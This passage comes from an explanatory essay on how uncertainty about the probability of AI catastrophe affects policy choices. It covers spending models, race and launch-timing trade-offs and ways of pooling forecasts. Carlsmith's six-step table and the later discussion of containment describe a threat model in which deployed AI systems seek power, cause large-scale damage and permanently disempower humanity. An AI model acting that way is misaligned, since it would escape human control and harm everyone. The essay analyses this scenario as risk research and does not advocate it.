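In Jones's baseline, spending an entire year's GDP lowers the risk from 1% to 0.75%. A second year's GDP would lower it to 0.625%, and no amount of money would lower it below 0.5%. Jones calculates that the best budget is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which leaves a risk of 0.67%, if only people now alive count. If one future generation as large as the present one also counts, the best budget rises to 29.5%.

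### When the best budget is zero

Spending nothing is best when even the first dollar, which achieves the most, buys less than a dollar of benefit. Jones derives an approximate test for this. He multiplies the share of the removable risk that spending one year's GDP would remove, the number of years of spending, and the value, in years of GDP, of removing all the removable risk. If the result is below 1, the best budget is zero.

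In the baseline, someone with forty years left today will have thirty left when the danger arrives. After discounting, those thirty years are worth about 120 years of consumption, so halving a 1% risk of losing them is worth 0.6 of a year's GDP. The test value is then 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3.

In Jones's August 2025 slides, the best budget falls to zero if any one of three inputs is five times smaller: the starting risk, the share of it that money can remove, or the effectiveness of the money. The test for whether to spend anything multiplies these inputs together, so dividing any of them by five lowers the result from 3 to 0.6, below the cut-off of 1. The budget falls steeply near the cut-off. If money can remove only 20% of the risk instead of 50%, the best budget is still 5.9% of GDP, but at 10% it is zero.

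With the other inputs at their baseline, spending passes the test only if the starting risk is above about 0.3%. The adviser who believes the risk is 0.12% would spend nothing, and the one who believes it is 20% would spend a great deal.

To account for uncertainty in the inputs, Jones ran the model 10 million times, drawing each input at random from the ranges in the table. The best budget averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was zero in 33.1% of runs, at least 1% of GDP in 65.1%, and rarely in between. When he widened the range for the starting risk to 0 to 10%, the average rose to 20.7% and the share of runs at zero fell to 12.8%. Gilson (2026), a Stanford article based on an interview with Jones, quotes him saying that even a 1% risk warrants "actions that are economically large and meaningful". A separate model in *The Economics of p(doom)* also supports very large spending at low probabilities.

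The 8.1% is an average of budgets that are each best for someone who knows the inputs. A government that has to choose one budget without knowing them can't assume that this average is the best choice.

### A problem with the units

Jones's baseline fails a simple check. Spending a year's GDP costs about $85,000 a person and lowers the risk by a quarter of a percentage point. Jones himself values each percentage point at $100,000, so that reduction is worth $25,000. Yet the optimal spending in his model is more than one and a half years' GDP over the decade.

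The cause seems to be the number of years in the test. The test counts the benefit of ten years of spending, which is about ten times that of one year, but only a tenth of the cost, because the model weighs a decade of spending against the loss of a single year's consumption. Counting the full cost lowers the test value from 3 to 0.3, and the best baseline budget becomes zero.

The correction is equivalent to multiplying Jones's risk figures by ten. His 15.8% of GDP becomes the best budget for a starting risk of 10%, and the minimum risk that justifies any spending rises from about 0.3% to about 3%. The simulation results then apply, roughly, to starting risks between 0 and 20%, and in most runs with a starting risk below 2%, the best budget would be zero. So the model still supports very large budgets for someone who accepts the AI researchers' median of 10%, but not at a risk of 1%.

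This result applies to sacrifices of whole percentage points of GDP and doesn't rule out smaller ones. Jones measures effectiveness by what a full year's GDP would achieve, and nobody has experience with spending on that scale. The first few billion dollars might achieve far more per dollar than the average.

The threshold formula gives a test that doesn't depend on Jones's spending curve. In his slides, he suggests $100 billion, about a third of 1% of US GDP, as an amount that is easy to justify. At $10 million each, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3.4 quadrillion. Leaving aside discounting, spending $100 billion once is worthwhile if it removes at least about 0.003 percentage points of risk. That is 2.5% of the total risk for the adviser who puts it at 0.12%, and 0.015% for the adviser who puts it at 20%. Both should agree to spend the money if they expect it to remove a tenth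 of the risk. If they expect it to remove 1%, only the adviser who puts the risk at 20% should agree.

In the forum discussion of Jones's work under *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (an OOM is an order of magnitude), one commenter raised the same problem, asking how much risk reduction each dollar buys. The commenter also feared that spending $100 billion a year could be worse for the world than spending nothing, since many people in the field already accuse each other of increasing the risk. Lashkari raises the related problem that most proposals for making AI safer also affect how fast it develops, so the money spent on them isn't the only thing to weigh.

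### What a life is worth to the person paying

The loss can be as uncertain as the probability. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, a published comment on Jones's work, infers the value of a life from US spending on protection against asteroids, which could also kill everyone. She estimates that about $3 billion of spending lowered the chance that an asteroid wipes out the US population by about 1.2 in 100,000 over ten years. This implies a value of around $0.75 million per life, a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones uses for a death ten years from now.

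Chevalier suggests several explanations. People may regard extinction as less bad than the sum of the individual deaths, or they may find very small probabilities hard to judge. Countries may also leave others to pay, because an asteroid defence protects everyone whether or not they paid. Only the first explanation is a reason to use a smaller loss in the formula. If it is right, every threshold based on $7.5 million a life should be ten times higher.

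A donor who can send money anywhere faces a stricter test than a government that protects its own citizens. Another commenter on the forum post notes that charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell save a life for about $5,000, so a billion dollars would save about 200,000 lives. To match that, a billion dollars spent on AI safety would have to lower the risk to the 8.3 billion people now alive by about 0.0024 percentage points. That is 2% of the risk if the estimate is 0.12%, and about 0.01% of it if the estimate is 20%. A donor could reasonably think that a billion dollars can remove 0.01% of the risk but not 2%, and for that donor a rough estimate isn't enough.

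### Choosing an amount

Halving the estimate either reverses a decision about whether to pay for something or has no effect on it. It nearly always changes the decision about how much to pay, but the change may be small, and there may still be reason to spend.

A simpler version of Jones's calculation has no cut-off. It assumes that every 1% increase in spending lowers the risk by at least 0.01% of its current level, which makes the best budget proportional to the risk. Lashkari calculates that a 1% risk calls for about $1,000 per person in total. The adviser who puts the risk at 0.12% would then spend about $120 per person, and the one who puts it at 20% would spend about $20,000. Both would spend something, though the amounts are very different.

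In Jones's full model the budget grows more slowly than the risk. With the units corrected, the best budget is 8.3% of GDP a year for a starting risk of 5%, 15.8% for 10% and 23.2% for 20%. Jones's equations also show what a government loses by planning for the wrong one. Suppose the true risk is 10%:

| Risk the government plans for | Budget, share of GDP a year | Risk that remains | Share of the possible gain achieved |
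|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the risk | 0 | 10% | 0 |
| 5% | 8.3% | 7.8% | 81% |
| 10% | 15.8% | 6.7% | 100% |
| 20% | 23.2% | 6.0% | 85% |

The gain is the improvement in the person's expected lifetime welfare, after subtracting the consumption they give up. A government that sets its budget using an estimate that is wrong by a factor of two in either direction still gets more than four-fifths of this gain, while a government that ignores the risk gets none of it. Close to the best budget, an extra dollar of spending brings about a dollar's worth of benefit, so spending somewhat too much or too little does little harm.

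Larger errors in the estimate cost far more. If the true risk is 0.12% and a government plans for 20%, it spends about $197,000 per person over the decade, at today's GDP, to cut the risk by about 0.05 percentage points. At $10 million a life, that cut is worth about $4,800 per person. If the true risk is 20% and the government plans for 0.12%, it spends nothing and misses the chance to cut the risk by 8 points, which would have cost $197,000 per person and been worth $800,000.

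## Decisions that change within the range of plausible estimates

A wrong estimate can lead a government to adopt a harmful policy, not just a budget that is too large or too small. Carl Shulman argued this in his reply to *Precise P(doom) isn’t very important for prioritization or strategy*. His main example is racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). A government that hurries lowers the chance that a hostile power gets there first but makes an accidental catastrophe more likely, so it has to know which danger is larger. Shulman thinks the same comparison affects how much accident risk companies will accept and how long they will delay a release for safety testing.

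Whether a government should slow down AI development can depend on whether the risk of catastrophe is 1% or 20%. Suppose that slowing down removes a tenth of the risk but makes a rival 20 percentage points more likely to win the race. If a rival's victory is a loss of 50 units and an existential catastrophe is a loss of 1,000, the rival's better chance of winning adds an expected loss of 10 units. The government should therefore slow down only if the risk is above 10 / (0.1 × 1,000), or 10%. At a risk of 1%, slowing down prevents an expected loss of only 1 unit, compared with 20 units at a risk of 20%. According to the post, it is enough to know that the risk is above 1%, because in a perfect world even a 1% chance of extinction would make everyone very cautious. In this example, that would be right only if the rival's better chance of winning added an expected loss of 1 unit or less.

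The rival may have accidents too. If the rival's haste cancels half the benefit of slowing down, the slowdown removes only a twentieth of the risk and the threshold rises to 20%.

In *How should we think about the decision relevance of models estimating p(doom)?*, Putera complained that Shulman named no cut-offs of this kind. Under bands that Putera made up, with cut-offs at 2% and 10%, the adviser who says 0.12% would race and the one who says 20% would not. The Metaculus users' figure of about 3% would make racing a last resort, and the AI researchers' median of 10% falls exactly on the upper cut-off. Real cut-offs would depend on how bad a rival's victory would be.

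*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) discusses a proposal from the AI Futures Project to cap the existential risk that each frontier company may incur at, for example, 1% a month. If one company's work carries a 20% risk over 18 months, it exceeds that cap at about 1.2% a month, but the same risk spread evenly over 75 years is far below it.

### Three forms of sensitivity analysis

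Sensitivity analysis means varying the inputs of a calculation to see which of them change the decision. A flip is a change in the best option caused by moving an input within its plausible range. The middle measure in the running example costs 1 unit, removes a tenth of the risk and has a threshold of 1%.

The simplest analysis varies one input and holds the others fixed. Suppose the analyst starts from a risk of 1.55%, the geometric midpoint of the plausible range, at which the measure gains 0.55 units. The low value for the loss is a tenth of the usual one, as Chevalier's asteroid comparison suggests, and the high value counts one future generation as large as the present one. The ranges for the share of the risk removed and for the cost are illustrative.

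| Input | Range | Net gain at the low end | Net gain at the high end | Choice flips at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk (p) | 0.12% to 20% | −0.88 | +19 | 1% |
| Share of the risk removed (r) | 0.01 to 0.5 | −0.85 | +6.75 | 0.065 |
| Loss (L) | 100 to 2,000 | −0.85 | +2.10 | 646 |
| Cost (C) | 0.5 to 2 | +1.05 | −0.45 | 1.55 |

Changing any one of the four inputs can flip the choice, because the benefit at the starting point is only 1.55 times the cost. But this result depends on the starting risk. At a risk of 20%, the benefit is 20 times the cost, and none of the lowest r, the lowest L or the highest C can reverse the choice alone. At 0.12%, no change to just one of those three inputs makes the measure worthwhile. Each adviser could therefore conclude that their decision is robust, even though they have reached opposite decisions.

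Varying one input at a time also misses the effect of combinations. At a risk of 20%, the measure is still justified if only r changes to 0.01 or only L changes to 100, but not if both change. The second form of the analysis therefore varies two inputs together, and the next table does this for the risk and the share of it that the measure removes, with C back at 1 and L at 1,000.

| Share removed (r) | Threshold (p*) | Gain at 0.12% | Gain at 3% | Gain at 10% | Gain at 20% |
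|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10% | −0.99 | −0.7 | 0 | +1 |
| 0.1 | 1% | −0.88 | +2 | +9 | +19 |
| 0.5 | 0.2% | −0.4 | +14 | +49 | +99 |

The threshold ranges from 0.2% to 10%, a factor of 50, depending on r, the measure's effectiveness. For estimates between those figures, the decision depends on r. A government certain that the risk was 3% would still need a better idea of r before it could decide. Doubt about effectiveness can matter as much as doubt about the risk, although people argue about it much less.

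In Gan's model, for example, AI goes from automating software engineering to outdoing top human experts at nearly everything over 18 months. The model starts from the AI Futures Project's estimate of a 75% chance of catastrophe. A regulator wants to keep the danger below a monthly ceiling and delay development by no more than 12 months, so that a rival can't take the lead. By the end of the period the danger without any protection would be about 57 times the ceiling, so safety research has to halve it about 5.8 times. If a laboratory put all its computing power into safety research, each halving would take about 2.9 months, and all of them would take at least 17.2 months. The 18-month period and the maximum delay allow only 30 months, so the regulator can't meet both limits if safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes. Nobody has measured that productivity, and Gan fitted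 it to the AI Futures Project's judgements.

In the third form, the analyst draws all the uncertain inputs at random many times and counts how often each option is best, as Jones did in his spending model. For the middle measure, suppose the analyst draws p between 0.12% and 20% and r between 0.01 and 0.5, with equal ratios equally likely, so that a risk between 0.2% and 0.4% comes up as often as one between 2% and 4%. The measure is worth adopting in 52% of draws. That share falls to 14% if r is fixed at 0.01 and rises to 90% if r is fixed at 0.5. It falls to 0% if p is fixed at 0.12% and rises to 100% if p is fixed at 20%.

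These percentages are less objective than they look because they depend on how the analyst draws the inputs. If the analyst keeps the same ranges but draws both inputs evenly in percentage points instead, about half the risks are above 10% and the measure is worth adopting in 97% of draws.

Drawing risk and r independently can also be misleading, because a world in which AI is very dangerous may be one in which safety measures work badly. If a higher risk always comes with a lower r, the measure is still worth adopting in 58% of draws, but its average gain falls from 3.9 units to 0.16.

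### How much risk faster growth is worth

Before his work on spending, Jones studied Shulman's question about accepting accident risk. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), he imagines an AI that raises economic growth from 2% to 10% a year but brings a one-time chance that everyone dies, and he calculates the highest risk at which deploying it is still the better choice. A low estimate of the risk favours acting, because acting here means deploying the AI.

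The answer depends mostly on risk aversion, a measure of how quickly extra money loses value as people get richer. The table gives the highest acceptable risk in three versions of the model.

| Risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the mortality | Unlimited consumption at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57.2% | 93.4% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

At a risk aversion of 1, which economists call logarithmic utility, every doubling of income adds the same amount of welfare. People should then accept roughly a one-in-three chance of extinction in exchange for decades of rapid growth. At a risk aversion of 2 or 3, welfare has an upper limit. People who already live well would gain little from becoming much richer compared with what they would lose by dying, so even unlimited consumption justifies only a small risk of extinction.

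Longer life changes this because extra years don't lose value in the same way. In the middle column, AI also cuts the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The planner can directly compare the years of life lost to extinction with those gained from better medicine, and the acceptable risk rises back above a quarter.

Two years later, in the talk *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Jones (2025) summarised the results as a maximum acceptable risk of 33% for logarithmic utility, "2% or less" for a risk aversion of 2 or 3, and 25% when AI halves mortality. The working paper gave 4.9% for a risk aversion of 2, so someone with that risk aversion who puts the risk at 3% would deploy under the working paper's figure but refuse under the talk's.

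The adviser who believes the risk is 0.12% should deploy the AI in every version of the model in the table. For the adviser who believes it is 20%, the choice depends on risk aversion. With 10% growth and no medical gains, Jones's formula gives a cut-off of 20% at a risk aversion of about 1.2, and of 10% at about 1.5. *The Economics of p(doom)* uses values from 0.7 to 2 and describes that range as comfortably covering the reasonable estimates. The second adviser's decision therefore changes within that range, even though the risk estimate stays at 20%. With an estimate of 3%, the decision doesn't change until risk aversion rises above 2.

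That range calls for some caution because few economists have applied this kind of utility function to extinction, as *The Economics of p(doom)* acknowledges. A value that describes how people treat ordinary changes in income may not describe how they would treat human extinction. Jones also counts a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people think the chance of extinction is worse, and for them every cut-off should be lower.

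In a simpler version of the model, society chooses how many years to run the AI and faces a risk of extinction in each. With logarithmic utility and a risk of 1% a year, the best plan is to run it for 40 years, which raises incomes 55-fold and carries a total extinction risk of about one in three. At 2% a year, the best plan is never to switch it on. Running the AI stops being worthwhile at about 1.7% a year, because Jones values a year of life at six times a year's consumption, so 10% annual growth justifies a yearly risk of at most a sixth of 10%. He says he made up the 1% and 2% figures, and that the range of uncertainty surely includes both.

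Jones leaves out the option of making the AI safer first. Houlden (2024) adds it in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, assuming that AI brings 30% growth and a 1% yearly risk, and that a six-month pause cuts this risk by a twentieth or a tenth. The pause helps only if risk aversion is fairly low and either people discount the future little or the pause achieves the larger cut. Otherwise it does harm by delaying growth. At best it adds 3.27% to the value of the future, and the losses are around 0.4%. A modest change in the effect of a pause can decide whether it helps, which supports Shulman's view that estimates affect the direction of a policy. But in these examples the answer depends on discounting and risk aversion as well as on the danger of AI.

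### When to launch superintelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) takes the probability that launching superintelligence kills everyone as an input and varies it from 1% to 99%. He compares launching to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal illness, since everyone now alive will eventually die without a launch. People have on average 40 years left, and he assumes that a successful launch would raise this to 1,400 by defeating ageing. If the only options are to launch now or never, launching gives people more years in expectation as long as the risk is below 97%. If a successful launch added only 20 years, the cut-off would be 33%.

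Waiting is often better than either option, because safety research may lower the risk in the meantime. But in the model, about 2.5% of people die each year while they wait. The table, calculated from Bostrom's formulas, gives the risk above which waiting is better than launching at once. In the last column, future years of life are discounted by 3% a year.

| Yearly fall in the risk from safety research | Wait if the risk is above | The same, with 3% discounting |
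|---|---|---|
| None | 97% (never launch) | 44% (never launch) |
| 1% | 69% | 37% |
| 10% | 19% | 15% |
| 50% | 3.4% | 3.2% |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.0% |

Discounting reverses the advice most sharply when there is no safety progress. At a risk of 50%, it changes the best choice from launching immediately to never launching, because the centuries of extra life count for much less. The tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* show that the best choice returns to launching immediately if life after the launch is also twice as good as life now. These reversals all happen at risks above the plausible range, but they would matter to someone who accepts Irving's coin-toss estimate.

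Within the plausible range, the launch decision depends most on how fast safety research lowers the risk. An adviser who puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.12% should launch at once at every rate of progress considered. An adviser who puts it at 20% should launch at once if research lowers the risk by 1% a year, wait about eight months if it lowers it by 10%, and wait about 2.6 years if it lowers it by 50%. At 90%, the wait falls to about 1.3 years because the research finishes sooner.

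Bostrom expects progress to be fastest just after developers have a system they can study, so he favours moving quickly to that point and then perhaps pausing for months or a few years. The safety tests he models during the pause can usually distinguish a terrible system from one that isn't obviously terrible, but can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one.

Changing either of two assumptions outside the table could lengthen the wait considerably. The first is that medical progress won't greatly extend life without superintelligence. Bostrom says that if people expected ageing to slow by 90% within five years without it, waiting 50 years for safer AI might make sense, but he doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is. The second is that only people now alive count. If future generations count too, a delay matters far less to them than extinction, and Bostrom's earlier work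 found that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they lowered the risk. When a reader questioned this assumption, he replied in the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he wouldn't argue that it was correct or that he endorsed it overall.

Counting only people alive today tends to favour taking the risk, though it doesn't always produce such high cut-offs. Jones's figure is 1.9% for people who are very averse to risk and gain no extra years of life. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, found it surprisingly easy for risks of a few percent to be rational for humanity, and concluded that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even larger ones.

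Critics have attacked Bostrom's conclusion more than his arithmetic. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads the paper as mostly a case for rushing, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. That is a little unfair, because although Bostrom lists many ways a pause could go wrong, he says his analysis doesn't by itself support any policy. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has called for a global ban on advanced AI, replied with a parable about an "Asteroid of Immortality". According to *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, the parable presents AGI as an incoming asteroid and Bostrom's hope of eternal life as the reasoning of a cult.

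Bostrom's table already covers part of this disagreement. On his assumptions, someone who thinks that launching is almost certain to kill everyone, and that safety research isn't working, should never launch. *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* doubts that evidence can settle the rest. Another year without a catastrophe fits both views, and news that an AI has found many software flaws might alarm one side and reassure the other, who expect it to bring regulation sooner. The paper is probably too pessimistic about evidence in general, since resolving the cruxes that Rosenberg and colleagues found would close some of the gap, though not much.

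### Telling a real flip from a harmless one

An analyst who varies enough inputs over wide enough ranges can make almost any decision flip. A flip should worry a decision-maker only if an input can cause it while staying within its defensible range, and if the loss from choosing wrongly is large compared with the other stakes.

The middle measure meets both conditions, since its threshold is well inside the plausible range and wrongly rejecting it can lose 19 times its cost. If the plausible range were only 0.8% to 1.2%, the better choice would still depend on where in that range the true probability lies, but a mistake would lose at most 0.2 units, so it would matter little whether the government adopted the measure.

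For an adviser who believes the risk is 20%, the decision under Jones's cut-offs also depends on whether risk aversion is 2 or close to 1. Both values are defensible, and the loss from choosing wrongly would be very large either way. Deploying the AI when risk aversion is really 2 would be about as bad as adding a 16% chance of extinction to a world without it. Refusing to deploy when risk aversion is close to 1 would give up a gain worth about 23% of all future welfare. For an adviser who believes the risk is 0.12%, nothing in Jones's table changes the choice.

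In Bostrom's model, the choice between launching at once and waiting can matter a little or a lot at the same 20% risk, depending on how fast safety research lowers that risk. If research lowers it by 10% a year, waiting eight months is better than launching at once, but adds only about ten months to an expected 1,120 years of life. If research lowers it by 50% a year, waiting 2.6 years adds about 150 years. Waiting that long when research lowers the risk by only 1% a year loses about 60 years. A more precise estimate of today's risk would therefore do little to settle the choice.

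## Which probability to compare with the threshold

Comparing an estimate with a threshold makes sense only if both assume the same event, period and policy, and most published estimates are described too briefly to check this. Carlsmith, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, gave one of the clearest estimates in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He estimated the chance that, by 2070, people lose control of AI systems that go on to disempower humanity permanently. He split this into six steps and gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones had happened.

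| Step, by 2070 | Probability, given the steps above |
|---|---|
| Building AI that plans, understands how power works and beats the best people at tasks that bring power is possible and affordable | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build such systems | 80% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
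| Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product of the six figures is 5.1%. Carlsmith calls this result unstable. It ranged from about 1% to about 40% when he put low and then high values into the steps. He would also add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that skip one of the steps.

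### Event, period and policy

A group of superforecasters who worked through the same six steps in 2023 put the last one at only 40%. They evidently thought that people could lose power to AI permanently without the future losing most of its value. Suppose two forecasters agree that the chance of permanent disempowerment is 1.5%. If one uses Carlsmith's 95%, the chance of an existential catastrophe is 1.4%, above the middle measure's 1% threshold. If the other uses the superforecasters' 40%, it is 0.6%, below the threshold. They disagree only about how bad disempowerment would be, so the government needs its own view on that. It can count only the disempowerments it considers catastrophic, or count them all and reduce the loss it assigns to them, but doing both makes the same correction twice.

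The definition of doom can make a much larger difference to an informal P(doom). Someone who takes doom to mean extinction might answer "close to 0%" even if they expect AI to kill almost everyone but keep a few thousand people alive.

The period matters most for measures that expire. Suppose a measure protects people for ten years and has a threshold of 5% over that time. If the 20% adviser thinks the danger is the same every year until 2100, the ten-year risk is 2.9% and the measure fails. If the adviser thinks half of the 20% falls in the next decade, the risk is 10% and the measure passes. Converting a ten-year risk into a risk by 2100 is just as unreliable. A 10% risk in every decade adds up to about 55% by 2100, well above the expensive measure's 30% threshold. But someone who expects one short dangerous period, when developers first build systems more capable than people, could say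 10% for this decade and hardly more for the century. Asking forecasters directly about the years the measure covers is safer.

Some estimates also assume that powerful AI arrives, while others include the chance that it doesn't. Carlsmith's 5.1% includes a 35% chance that the systems he describes won't be feasible by 2070. A laboratory that has already built one should set the probability of feasibility to 100%, which raises the total to 7.9%. The superforecasters gave a 1% chance that his whole argument would hold by 2070. They gave a 6% chance of an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200, assuming that AGI arrives by 2070. A measure with a 5% threshold is justified at 6% but not at 1%, although the same group gave both figures.

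Finally, the forecast and the threshold must assume the same policy. Few people forecast what would happen if nobody did anything. Some of the concerned participants behind the 20% figure lowered their forecasts because politicians had begun to pay attention to AI, so the 20% already includes some expected response. The threshold, however, applies to the risk *without* the measure. For example, a package that costs 150 units and removes half the risk has a threshold of 30%. If an adviser is 80% sure that the government will adopt the package and puts the overall risk at 20%, the adviser must think the risk is 33.3% without the package and 16.7% with it. A government that compares 20% with 30% will reject a package that is worth adopting, because the 20% already includes the adviser's expectation that the government will probably adopt it.

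The government should therefore ask each adviser for two numbers, the risk if it adopts the measure and the risk if it doesn't. Both should account for what companies and other governments would probably do in each case.

### Combining estimates that disagree

Even when estimates are comparable in every respect, a government may have to combine them. Different ways of doing this give very different answers for 0.12% and 20%, the medians of two groups that argued for weeks without converging. The arithmetic mean adds the estimates and divides by two. The geometric mean multiplies them and takes the square root. The geometric mean of odds divides each probability by the chance that the event doesn't happen, takes the geometric mean of the resulting odds, and converts it back into a probability. The table gives each adviser equal weight.

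| Pooling rule | 0.12% and 20% | With a third adviser at 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 10.1% | 6.7% |
| Geometric mean | 1.55% | 0.29% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.7% | 0.31% |

A measure that costs 5 units and removes a tenth of the risk has a threshold of 5%. It passes if the government uses the arithmetic mean of the two advisers' estimates and fails if it uses the other averages. Suppose the government thinks each adviser is equally likely to be correct. The measure gains 15 units if the true risk is 20% and loses 4.88 if it is 0.12%. The average is a gain of 5.06 units, which is what the formula gives for the arithmetic mean, 10.06%. Putting 1.7% into the formula gives a loss of 3.3 units, which would lead the government to turn down a measure that it should expect to do good.

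The plain geometric mean can also give probabilities that don't add up to 100%. The two advisers put the chance of survival at 99.88% and 80%, which have a geometric mean of 89.4%. The geometric mean for catastrophe is 1.55%, so the total is only about 91%, although one or the other must happen. With the geometric mean of the odds, the two probabilities add up to 100%.

There is still a good case for pooling odds. Two large evaluations of forecasting found it more accurate than the arithmetic mean or the median. It also handles new evidence sensibly: a discovery that doubles every forecaster's odds doubles the pooled odds too. It seems best suited to people who read the same evidence slightly differently. For combining models whose assumptions can't all be true, one of its main advocates recommends the arithmetic mean. The two advisers look more like the second case, because they know each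 other's arguments and still disagree about how the world works, so at least one of them is badly wrong.

The arithmetic mean doesn't require equal weights. Assuming one of the two advisers is right, the 5-unit measure is worth adopting if the chance that it is the 20% adviser is at least about 25%. For the middle measure, that chance needs to be only about 4.4%. A government may find it easier to judge whether the 20% adviser has at least a one-in-four chance of being right than to produce its own estimate of the risk.

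The way forecasters answer can affect the pooled figure as much as their beliefs do. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, describes a Forecasting Research Institute survey of college graduates. When asked for a percentage, they gave a median of 2% for extinction caused by AI by 2100. When researchers mentioned the odds of some rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for an answer in the form "1 in X", the median was 1 in 30 million. The arithmetic mean of the two medians is 1%, and the geometric mean is about 1 in 39,000. Geometric pooling therefore depends heavily on whether a skeptic says one in a thousand or one in a million, a distinction people are very bad at making.

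The arithmetic mean has the opposite weakness: one very high answer can dominate it. If the third adviser in the table said 99% instead of 0.01%, the mean would rise to about 40%. Some high answers may come from misplaced modesty. titotal imagines a man who knows nothing about volcanoes and gives a 5% chance that the Yellowstone supervolcano will erupt within 50 years, because anything lower would feel overconfident. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000. Averaging can't correct this kind of mistake, so a government that suspects one should give that answer less weight.

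### A simulation that puts the risk at 1.6%

The 2022 essay *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* is the best-known attempt to apply this kind of reasoning to a whole model of AI risk. Its headline estimate of the risk from out-of-control AGI is 1.6%, far below what most of the people surveyed for it believed.

The survey used Carlsmith's steps, but it assumed that AGI is invented and added a step to exclude cases in which people deliberately order an AI to cause the catastrophe. Forty-two people who follow AI risk gave a probability for each step, and 14 of them described themselves as at least marginally expert. Multiplying the average answers for each step gave an overall risk of 18.7%. The respondents gave an average of 23.2% when asked for the overall risk directly.

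The author then ran a simulation 5,000 times. Each run picked one respondent's answer at random for each step and multiplied the answers to get an overall risk. About a third of the runs came out below 1% and about half below 3%, while 7.6% came out above 35%. The geometric mean of the odds was 1.6%, but the arithmetic mean of the same runs was 9.65%.

Low results are common because a single low answer is enough to produce one. Four steps at 60% and one at 10% multiply to 1.3%, and a final step at 100% leaves the result unchanged. The method comes from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on why we see no aliens. Suppose a coin toss decided whether the universe has 10 billion other civilisations or none. The average is 5 billion, but an empty sky shouldn't surprise anyone. The author concludes that averages mislead when uncertainty spans orders of magnitude, and that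 we probably live in a world where the risk is below 3%.

Critics replied in the essay's discussion that the comparison fails because the alien average is a *number* of civilisations, while the AI average is itself a probability. If a coin toss decides whether the risk is 3% or 33%, the chance of catastrophe before anyone sees the coin is 18%. One critic pointed out that the essay's own results rule out 1.6% as the overall risk. The 7.6% of runs above 35% contribute at least 2.7 percentage points, even if the risk in every other run is zero.

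The critics are right about the overall risk, and the simulation's own arithmetic supports them. When the draws are independent, the arithmetic mean of the runs is simply the product of the arithmetic means of the steps, which the author later worked out as 9.74%. Spreading the answers out more widely would not lower it. (The 18.7% is higher because the author had averaged the answers to each step by pooling odds, which gives extra weight to answers close to 100%.)

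Even 9.65% may understate what the respondents believe, because the simulation mixes answers from different people. Suppose one person gives 10% for each of six steps and another gives 99% for each. Their overall estimates are one in a million and 94%, which average 47%. If a simulation draws each step from either person at random, the average falls to 2.6%, because most runs include at least one 10% answer. When the author kept each respondent's answers together, the arithmetic mean rose to about 17.3%, and the geometric mean of odds to 2.3%.

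titotal gives an example from politics of what can go wrong when people treat steps as independent. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, by assuming that he had a 50% chance of surviving each of six stages. Trump won, and the most likely mistake was to ignore the connection between the stages, since whatever carries a candidate through one may carry him through the next. In the same way, if AI turns out to be harder to control than expected, several of Carlsmith's later steps may become more likely together.

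The 1.6% also depends on a few very low answers. When the author dropped the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each step, at a reader's request, the geometric mean of odds rose to around 7%. The author had already changed every answer of 0% to 1%, because odds of zero would have made the calculation impossible.

### When the spread matters

The arithmetic mean is the right summary for a government that has to choose now, because the benefit of a measure that removes a fixed share of the risk is proportional to that risk. The same is true of Jones's spending model if only the starting risk is in doubt. The best single budget is then the one for the average risk, which is not the same as the average of the best budgets for each possible risk. A median or a geometric mean can describe a typical forecaster's view, and the share of runs above a threshold shows how likely a measure is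 to pay for itself. But a measure can be worth taking even if it probably won't pay for itself, as is the case with most insurance.

The spread between the advisers' estimates matters when the government can learn which adviser is right before it acts. Without that information, the 5-unit measure gains 5.06 units on average, whether one adviser says 0.12% and the other 20% or both say 10.06%. If both say 10.06%, the information doesn't change the average gain. If they disagree, the government would adopt the measure only after learning that the risk was 20%. It would then gain 15 units half the time and nothing otherwise, an average of 7.5.

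*'Dissolving' AI Risk* is stronger where it argues that funders should spend much more on finding out whether the world is high-risk or low-risk, because the right strategy differs so much between the two. In a high-risk world it might be worth giving up much of AI's economic benefit, while in a low-risk world governments could treat AI roughly as they treat natural pandemics. The paper also concludes that the step that best separates dangerous runs from safe ones is whether people could still contain an AI that was already seeking power. Respondents differed most on this step, with self-described experts putting the chance of failure at 75.9%, against 57.0% for the whole group.

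It isn't clear how much of this spread anyone could resolve. The simulated worlds are mixtures of survey answers, and two people can give the same answer for different reasons. One person may say 50% because they think the outcome depends on luck that nobody can predict. Another may say 50% because they don't know whether containment is easy or nearly impossible, which research could settle. The survey asked only for a single number, so we can't tell these cases apart.

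### What Carlsmith's revision changes

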